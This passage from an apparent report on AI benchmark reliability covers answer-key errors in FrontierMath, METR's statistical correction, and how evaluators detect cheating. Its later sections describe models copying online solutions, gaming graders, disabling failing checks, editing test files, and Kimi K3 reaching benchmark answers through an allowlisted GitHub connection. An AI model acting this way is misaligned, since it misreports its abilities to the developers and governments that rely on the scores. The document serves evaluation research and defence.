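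| Yue and Vance | 5,406 questions | 12 models agree on an answer other than the key | 69 flagged, 63 confirmed as wrong keys, 6 unresolved |

The yields are not comparable as error rates, because Zhai and colleagues examined every question, while Yue and Vance looked for questions on which the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Such agreement is rarely a false alarm, but many errors don't produce it. An evaluator with little time should start with those questions but should not assume the rest are correct.

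### When the tested models help correct the key

If an evaluator changed the key whenever the models agreed against it, the models' shared mistakes would be scored as correct. This risk depends on the models and the difficulty of the questions, so it may be larger than Yue and Vance's 63 out of 63 suggests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight AI-generated answers to each question on medical tests. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key 13.4% of the time on a fairly standard test and 79% of the time on a very hard one. Faulty keys may account for some of these cases, but they could hardly explain a rate of 79%.

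Models can also share a tendency to omit details. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered one question with the same chemical product, and all left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure, which the answer key required. An evaluator who trusted their agreement would have relaxed the key and made the question easier.

This kind of search also mainly finds errors that lower scores. It can find questions on which a model was right and the key wrong, but not those on which both made the same mistake, which raise scores. Scores will therefore tend to rise after such an audit, even if the original errors included both kinds. To check for this, an evaluator can have experts solve a random sample of the problems that models passed.

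An organization that corrects an answer key may also have an interest in the results. Zhai's team included members of the group that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, and it tested Qwen models on the corrected exam. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, the third-smallest rise among the seven models in the results table. But the paper lists an eighth model, Qwen3.5-Plus, that is missing from the table, and the gains in the text differ from those in the table by up to a percentage point. GPT-5.5's reported role in Epoch's audit posed less of a conflict, because people reviewed the flags and a competing developer's model ranked first.

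### How Epoch AI disclosed the errors

Epoch disclosed the errors better than the maintainers did in most of the earlier cases. It warned readers a month before it had a fix and gave a rough figure, so they could discount the old scores. It then recomputed scores on the corrected problems, gave the new test a version number and published a changelog. It also kept the page for version 1 online, labelled "old".

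The changelog for version 2 gives only the number of problems corrected and removed in each group of tiers. The one for January's corrections was much more detailed; Epoch named the models it had regraded and re-run. Epoch can't describe private problems in public without spoiling them, but it could have published how many errors were in the questions, the answer keys and the checking code. That would have helped other benchmark developers decide what to check.

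Epoch has put some smaller corrections where few readers would look. In a footnote to the October 2025 article, Epoch disclosed that it had run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high because of a bug. The corrected score for high effort on its standard set-up was 27%, against 25% for medium. Someone who had seen only the original score would be unlikely to come across the footnote.

### OpenAI's funding and access

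Epoch had been much slower to disclose who paid for FrontierMath. It explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly name it as the funder. Epoch asked for permission before the launch in November 2024 but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Even then, Epoch disclosed the partnership but not OpenAI's ownership and access.

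The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them didn't know. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer said they believed most contractors expected that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. According to Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

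Epoch AI admitted that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent". In *What is Epoch*, Epoch called the late disclosure a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them.

Epoch withholds some solutions from OpenAI, so comparing a model's scores on problems with and without shared solutions can help test whether access improved its results. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with shared solutions and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of those with shared solutions and 55% of the other 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.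 This is mildly reassuring, but the withheld sets are small, and these were version 1 problems, so wrong answer keys may have been more common in one group than in the other.

In November 2026, Epoch AI still disclosed on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had "exclusive access to a subset", and linked to a conflict-of-interest statement. The notice is prominent and accurate, but it omits the size of the subset, which included most of the problems in version 1.

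The contract also made the errors harder to find. Epoch can't share the commissioned questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission, so outsiders could not check the answers as Cuadron and colleagues did for τ-bench. Secrecy protects a benchmark from contamination, but it leaves the evaluator to find nearly all of its own mistakes.

Epoch's later benchmarks avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers the checking programs for its collection of unsolved problems to anyone for a fee, on the same terms and with no exclusive access. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 open problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A model has to prove or disprove each statement, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. But each problem still has to be translated into Lean, and if the translation is wrong,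 a model can get credit for a valid proof of a different statement.

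## METR's correction of its time-horizon estimates

METR's mistake was in the statistics that turn hundreds of passes and fails into one time horizon, so it affected the estimate for every model METR had measured, even if every run was graded correctly. The errors in FrontierMath, by contrast, were in individual problems, and answers to the sound problems were still graded correctly.

These estimates influence people well outside AI research. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of time horizons helped build support for slowing AI development. They name US Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the advocates of a slowdown.

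### How passes and fails become hours

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task takes humans longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a human needs. For each model, METR estimates *h*, which sets how far along the time axis the curve lies, and β, which sets how steeply it falls.

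Since σ(0) is 1/2, the model has an even chance of success when log *h* equals log *t*. The 50% horizon is therefore simply *h*. For the 80% horizon, σ(*x*) has to be 0.8, which requires e^(−*x*) = 1/4, or *x* = log 4. Setting β(log *h* − log *t*) equal to log 4 and solving for *t* gives:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The model succeeds on half of tasks that take a person 12 hours and on 80% of tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. With the same *h* and a steeper curve (β = 1), the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

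METR estimates *h* and β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the curve that makes the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. For the confidence interval, it repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

### A penalty on steep curves

Alexander Barry explained the mistake in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a technical note for METR. The code had not been maximizing the likelihood alone:

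```
intended:  maximize  log-likelihood
actual:    maximize  10 × log-likelihood − β²
```

Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. This one pulled β towards zero, where the curve is flat and an AI is as likely to complete a week-long task as a one-minute task. METR had no good reason to favour flatter curves.

A curve that is too shallow still has to fit the results, so it tilts around the point that they pin down best. For a strong model, that point is on tasks it usually completes, because the suite contains few tasks that are too hard for it. Flattening the curve there pushes the 50% crossing further out. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its curve tilts around a point below 50%, and the crossing moves closer in. Here are two invented models, each with β reduced from 0.60 to 0.55:

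| | Point the results pin down | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70% success at 3 hours | 12.3 hours → 14.0 hours | 73 minutes → 68 minutes |
| Weak model | 30% success at 20 minutes | 4.9 minutes → 4.3 minutes | 29 seconds → 21 seconds |

The 80% horizon falls in both cases, because the 80% point lies on the short-task side of both pivots.

Consistent with this pattern, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' 50% horizons less, while 80% horizons generally rose. According to Aigazine, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of six to nearly 98 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected estimate as about 12.0 hours.

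The penalty raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones, so it would also have made progress look faster, though probably not by much. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, for a later fit that removed the penalty and added more models.

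Neither METR's changelog nor Barry's note names the person who found the mistake. Barry writes that the model used the penalty until the correction on March 3, 2026. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, so the mistake apparently lasted about a year.

A quick test on artificial data would have exposed the error. An evaluator can generate passes and fails from a curve with a known horizon, then check whether the analysis code recovers that horizon. A second analyst could also have compared the code with the published formula or refitted the data with the penalty switched off. The repair was just as easy. METR left the penalty in the code but raised the multiplier on the likelihood from 10 to 100,000, which makes the β² penalty negligible.

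### How METR disclosed it

The changelog entry for March 3 reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It gives neither the size nor the direction of the change. METR also posted about the correction on X and listed it among its recent work in its *Progress Report* (2026). Barry's note, published on March 20, gave the formula, the typical size of the effect and a chart of the old and new estimates for every model.

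Together these make a good correction, with a date, an explanation and revised results. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so a reader can repeat the calculation with and without the penalty. The changelog is the weakest part because it doesn't give the size of the error, and someone checking an old figure would look there first. A sentence saying that the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to a fifth would have told most readers what they needed to know.

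### The search for further errors

Because the analysis had contained one clear mistake and might contain others, Barry varied the rest of it. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time and the one whose estimate depended most on analytical choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
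| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| A different sample of tasks (the published interval) | Often half to double | Not given separately |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve treats success on these tasks as almost certain, so a few failures flatten it, much as the penalty did. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. Because the estimate can drop when a model does better, it isn't reliable to within a few hours.

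About 15% of the tasks have public solutions. Excluding them lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized those machine-learning tasks. Barry suspects the drop just reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks.

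Task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated. To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only.

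Barry correctly concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are extremely wide and account only for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Most of his changes lowered the 50% horizon, so they don't cancel out. The last figure is below the six-hour lower bound first published for Opus 4.6, although removing the penalty would probably have lowered that bound too. A reader in March 2026 would have done better to assume that the model's horizon was probably below 12 hours than that it was equally likely to be above or below.

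### Re-scoring runs, and GPT-5.4

METR's routine checks, by contrast, focus on the runs. METR has people review and re-score runs flagged for cheating, and it checks whether the model had enough tokens, since running out would lower its score.

Re-scoring can change estimates more than the statistical mistake did. METR added GPT-5.4 to its page on April 10, 2026. The model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR discounted reward hacking. This problem matters especially on the longest tasks, because there are few of them and they largely determine a strong model's horizon. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

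The changelog records only that METR added GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published the estimates with and without the disputed runs. This is more useful because reviewers can disagree about what counts as cheating, and readers can see from a wide gap between the estimates that the result depends heavily on those judgements.

METR improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance during the winter before it added GPT-5.4. But once the reviewers finish, the results go straight into the analysis code. None of the routine checks METR describes tests that code, so even perfect grading would not have revealed the penalty.

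METR also discloses which recent models lack a time-horizon estimate. In spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page, and explained that it publishes an estimate for a public model once it is confident in the estimate. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### Version 1.1 of the task suite

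On January 29, 2026, a few weeks before the correction, METR made a larger change when it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both.

METR says the tasks it removed or modified generally had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack. It removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, for a total of 55, or 32% of the original suite. Some of these changes may have been minor improvements, so 32% is not an error rate. Still, the changes suggest that METR's tasks had many of the same faults as the benchmarks in the earlier cases.

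METR re-ran or otherwise re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or had been far from the best models of their time. Some of the estimates changed more than they later did when METR removed the penalty:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
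| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. The two versions therefore measure slightly different things, and METR keeps both on its page.

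METR moved to new testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to AISI's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, with o3's horizon at 94 minutes compared with 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested in both systems had nearly identical horizons. An evaluator that changes its tasks and software together needs this kind of comparison to tell which change affected the scores.

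The new version more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, and narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5. But METR had actual human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Objections from outside METR

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticizes those human times. METR recruited software engineers, largely through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task from them. It paid them by the hour, so slower workers could earn more, though it also offered bonuses for speed and success. METR found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such contractors on problems from its own code.

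METR accepts part of this criticism. It says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, and that a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. That definition is legitimate, but people who quote the chart often just say "humans". Thomas Kwa, who helped create the measure, argues in a note for METR that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's horizon. If every task length were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too high but the doubling time would not change.

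Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform, since an expert may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. Kwa considers this a limited problem because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A rough calculation partly supports him. If the lengths of the shortest tasks were correct and those of the longest were overstated fivefold, models would have made 11 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be about 20% longer. With an eighteenfold overstatement, it would be about 45% longer. Progress would be exponential and fast in both cases. But the distortion could be larger over a single year, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that METR might have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 for this reason.

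In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) directly tested the effect of uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%, far less than Witkin's argument would suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, so at least one fault in the human data understates the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks and asked METR for it.

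Witkin also worries about contamination, because solutions to many of the original tasks were public. Barry's comparison with private tasks largely addresses this concern for most models, though less clearly for Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates for some older models fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Their method also predicts held-out results better than METR's, which makes this one of the strongest statistical criticisms. The criticism matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

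The 80% horizons are less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, argued that METR's estimates of them were about ten times too high. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR disputed this in the comments, and the author withdrew part of the explanation. The statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for the best AI models, and he suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Competent analysts using much the same data had reached estimates that differed by far more than the regularization mistake had changed METR's. The reanalysis also found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the data about equally well, which is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations from the chart.

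*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* suggests that METR's figures may be too low, whereas some other critics think they are too favourable to AI. The paper compares models' success rates with people's, because people also fail long tasks. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

### The tasks of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of the suite, and METR needed longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of METR's latest tests. These include tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Continued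 improvement on a wider range of tasks makes it less likely that a few flawed tasks produced the earlier gains.

The tests also include work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests partly address the complaint that METR uses only tidy problems, and the results show why a long time horizon doesn't mean a model can take over any job of that length.

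Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is much wider. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that at 80% success the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those companies report for real work. Much of that gap may come from the extrapolation and differences in how each company defines a task. Naam criticizes what people infer from METR's measurements more than the measurements themselves, and he credits METR with trying to close the gap.

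Open-ended tasks will make METR's mistakes harder to find. Barry, Nguyen and Fithian could all refit the old results because each run had ended in a pass or a fail. When METR's staff decide whether a model's work is useful, outsiders can check that decision only by reading and judging the work themselves.

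## Reading transcripts to find invalid results

A score doesn't show how a model passed, so finding invalid passes usually requires reading transcripts. In late 2025, CAISI published a review of logs from its own agent tests, which it had collected for other purposes.

CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for signs of cheating. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a pass, and CAISI kept adjusting the tool to make it more accurate. The tool may still have missed some cases, so the counts are minimums.

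### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

CAISI counts a solution as cheating if the evaluator didn't intend it, even if the model broke no stated rule. *Background*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that a test can fail to measure the intended ability whether or not the model knew it was doing something wrong. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that exploits a loophole.

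Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's hacking tests. AISI uses a narrower definition of cheating that covers only actions outside a task's scope or rules, so the two institutes' rates are not comparable.

CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent uses information that it wouldn't have in the real situation, such as a published answer. This can happen even with tasks too new to have been in the model's training data. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. The table shows the cases of successful cheating that people confirmed.

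| Benchmark | Tasks | Looked up the solution | Gamed the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40 | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | None reported |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 498 | o3 twice | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench (known vulnerabilities), CAISI's private version | 15 | None reported | Five models, on several tasks |

The Cybench challenges come from past competitions, and many have solutions online. GPT-5 and o3 searched for these solutions and copied the secret string that proves a challenge is solved. In a separate incident, CAISI realized that agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them.

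On CVE-Bench, the agent is supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability to cause an effect, such as making a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded one server with random data until it went down. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so the model passed. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that fixing those tasks would remove much of the problem. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so evaluators can't assume that only the strongest models find such loopholes.

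On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each task, about 2,490 runs in all, and confirmed seven invalid passes. Counting them as failures would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point and o3's by 0.4. In one of these passes, o4-mini disabled a failing check in the code instead of fixing the bug that made it fail. CAISI also looked for the version-history leak and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes to the code in some runs, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

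Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI examined for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the secret string at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, and o4-mini had the most instances, with eight. The edits had no effect because the software already restored those files before grading.

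CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install software packages, and it says it is changing that set-up. It also plans to adopt the fixes from a newer version of CVE-Bench. More broadly, it advises that tasks and graders must capture what the evaluator intends and withstand a model that looks for ways around them.

NIST mentions another way to find models that cheat. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret transcripts, but it probably overstates how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can also pass by doing the work.

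### How reliable automated reading is

CAISI did not measure how many cases its tool missed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues tested similar tools against human reviewers in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Their "scanners" instruct a language model to read a transcript and rate one kind of fault from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear fault that affects whether the task passes). A rating of 2 or more counts as a flag.

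They chose four faults, based on the checklist by Zhu and colleagues: access to the answer (for example, through a leftover solution file), answers that a model could guess, instructions that leave the answer's format unclear, and broken tools or environments.

The team wrote the scanners using one set of transcripts, then tested them on a second set from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, KernelBench, CVE-Bench and τ²-bench. Real faults were so rare in the first set that the team also planted some. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each served as the judge, and people reviewed 742 transcripts from the second set. In the table, precision is the share of the scanner's flags that reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of the faults found by reviewers that the scanner also flagged.

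| Fault | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: recall | Sonnet 4.6: precision | Sonnet 4.6: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 39% | 70% | 62% | 42% |
| Guessable answer | 62% | 93% | 69% | 44% |
| Unclear answer format | 37% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| Broken tool or environment | 16% | 74% | 12% | 17% |

Only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools was right. Commands often fail in ordinary work, and telling a fault from part of the task requires knowledge of how the benchmark is meant to run. On CORE-Bench, for example, installing missing software is part of the test, but GPT-5.4 often flagged it as a fault. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged ordinary messages from the simulated customer as leaked information, while Sonnet 4.6 did not.

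These figures are uncertain. The reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so GPT-5.4's true recall, estimated at 74%, could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while judging the second set, which may have made them more likely to agree with the scanners.

An evaluator can combine the two judges' ratings in different ways. For detecting access to the answer, flagging a transcript when either judge objects gives a recall of 75% and a precision of 37%. Averaging their ratings and rounding down gives a recall of 39% and a precision of 64%. If people are going to check every flag, the first option is better, because a false alarm takes some time to check, while a missed fault continues to affect the score.

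The scanners did find real faults. On one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting chart, but it took the labels from the plotting code without running anything. Other CORE-Bench answers were easy to guess, such as a p-value of "<0.05", which is common in scientific papers. The grader could also be too strict, rejecting "light blue" when the answer was "blue".

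On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found in the version history the later fix for a Django bug and copied it, including the programmer's comment. The benchmark's maintainers had begun distributing repaired environments in 2025, but the copy used in this 2026 study still contained the fix. Corrections to a benchmark don't automatically reach other people's copies, so evaluators need to check their own.

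Some cases were hard for people to classify too. On a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it had apparently memorized from the target program's public source code. A real attacker could also know that key. Both judges and the human reviewer rated this as only a possible fault.

Mohl and colleagues recommend scanners as a supplement to human review, partly because of the false alarms and partly because some problems don't appear in transcripts. A faulty grader may leave no trace there. A leaked answer may go unnoticed if the model never looks for it, so the same benchmark can seem sound with one model and flawed with another. The researchers suggest running agents that deliberately try to cheat, which would expose more of these weaknesses.

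They also calculate how many transcripts an evaluator has to read before it can trust a clean result. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a fault and a human reviewer notices 80% of those. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript, and about a 5% chance (0.96^75) of finding none in 75. If the reviewer finds no faults in 75 transcripts, the true rate is therefore probably below 5%.

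If a scanner is assumed to have a recall of 50%, the number of transcripts needed rises to about 120. Several of the scanners had lower recall. At Sonnet 4.6's recall of 17% for broken tools, the number is about 350. All of these figures are for a random sample of transcripts, but evaluators often read the suspicious ones first.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key on GitHub

In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security found an invalid result while testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on defensive security work. Frontier had built its test environment with AISI's Inspect software and expected the environment to block the model's access to outside information.

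The environment had an allowlist, a list of sites it could contact, so that it could download software packages. GitHub was on the list, and the benchmark's public repository there included the solutions. The model checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the repository and read the answer. Frontier wrote in its report that "the model didn't solve the task natively at all" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*).

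Frontier was running its own test with the UK AI Safety Institute's free software, and the model used a connection that the environment allowed. Frontier published the finding on August 6 under the headline *Chinese model Kimi K3 breaks UK AI Safety Institute benchmark evaluations*, which many readers would take to mean that the model had defeated a test run by the British government.

Press reports made stronger claims. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, a Reuters story, said that Kimi K3 had "escaped" an environment developed by the institute. On August 7, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) said the model "broke out", and The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that the model had reached the open internet.

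On August 8, Frontier clarified that the model did not have unrestricted internet access. The allowlist blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* concludes that this "was not an escape", and contrasts it with an incident in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of a closed environment.

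Kimi K3's result was invalid either way, since the model had read the answer. But the clarification matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the model is, because using an open connection takes far less skill than breaking through a closed one and shows less willingness to defy restrictions.

The correction did not reach most of the places where the original claim appeared. ComplexDiscovery's article describes the clarification but lists Frontier's post among its sources under the original headline. The Next Web's story stayed online without a correction. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, another copy of the Reuters story, also kept its headline and wording.

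New articles differed on how much of the internet the model had reached. In *Kimi K3 против песочницы*, a Russian report from August 8, Antipov (2026) said both that the model had reached the open internet and that it could access only a few sites. Two days later, Paganini gave the clarified account, while Ticong (2026) still began *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* by saying that the model had accessed "the public internet".

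Errors also entered a reference database where someone looking up the incident years from now may well start. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, places the tests "in the UK", apparently confusing where the software came from with where the tests took place. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

Frontier corrected the main factual error quickly, within two days. But it should also have changed the headline, because many people read only the headline and other publications copy it. A note at the top of the post with the old and new wording would have made the change clear to anyone who had already cited the post.

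AISI objected to the word "escape", and according to Ticong, its spokesperson also called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect, for which AISI publishes detailed guidance. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. These statements don't settle whether the permissive allowlist came with the benchmark or was Frontier's own. Either way, Frontier needed to check the environment before the run because it was reporting the results.

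Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also claimed that the incident suggested Kimi K3 lacked internal guardrails that other models have. The evidence for this is weak, because Frontier itself warned that other strong models with the same access would probably find the same shortcut, and CAISI had already caught GPT-5 and o3 copying solutions from the web. To support the claim, Frontier would have had to run several models in the same faulty environment and compare how often they looked up the answer.

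The Next Web reports that Singer told Bloomberg the missing guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". Reading an answer on GitHub is poor evidence of hacking skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a better source, and it found the model significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models. Frontier sells model evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result.

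Frontier could have caught the fault by testing the network before the run, but only if it had tried an address that wasn't blocked. Most sites were blocked, so an evaluator that tried one at random would probably have concluded that they all were. The test has to cover the places where the answers are, such as the benchmark's own repository and sites with published solutions. Paganini reports that Frontier now recommends blocking all connections by default and auditing the model's commands and network traffic as well as its final score.

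An evaluator can also install the required packages beforehand so that no connection has to stay open. CAISI and Frontier had both left connections open so that agents or machines could download software, and the answers could be reached through those connections.

### Scoring an invalid run

An evaluator that finds an invalid run can count it as a failure, exclude it, or fix the fault and rerun the task. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks once. Model A passes 60, but transcripts show that it copied the answer in 20 of those. Model B passes 45 without cheating. When the evaluator blocks access to the answers and reruns those 20 tasks, model A passes 12.

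| Treatment of the 20 invalid runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45% |
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 (40%) | 45% |
| Exclude them | 40 of 80 (50%) | 45% |
| Repeat them after repair | 52 of 100 (52%) | 45% |

Model B is ahead if the invalid runs count as failures, and model A is ahead under the other rules. An evaluator that chose the rule after seeing these scores could put either model first. Even an honest evaluator could do this, because each rule has a reasonable argument for it and people tend to find an argument more convincing when it supports the result they expected.

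Counting the runs as failures takes little work and gives models no credit for cheating. But it treats model A as unable to solve any of the 20 tasks, which is usually too harsh. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model that had copied solutions from GitHub still passed about two-thirds of those tasks after Dan and colleagues blocked the site. Scoring a model as unable to do any of the tasks it cheated on could mislead a developer or government that wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous.

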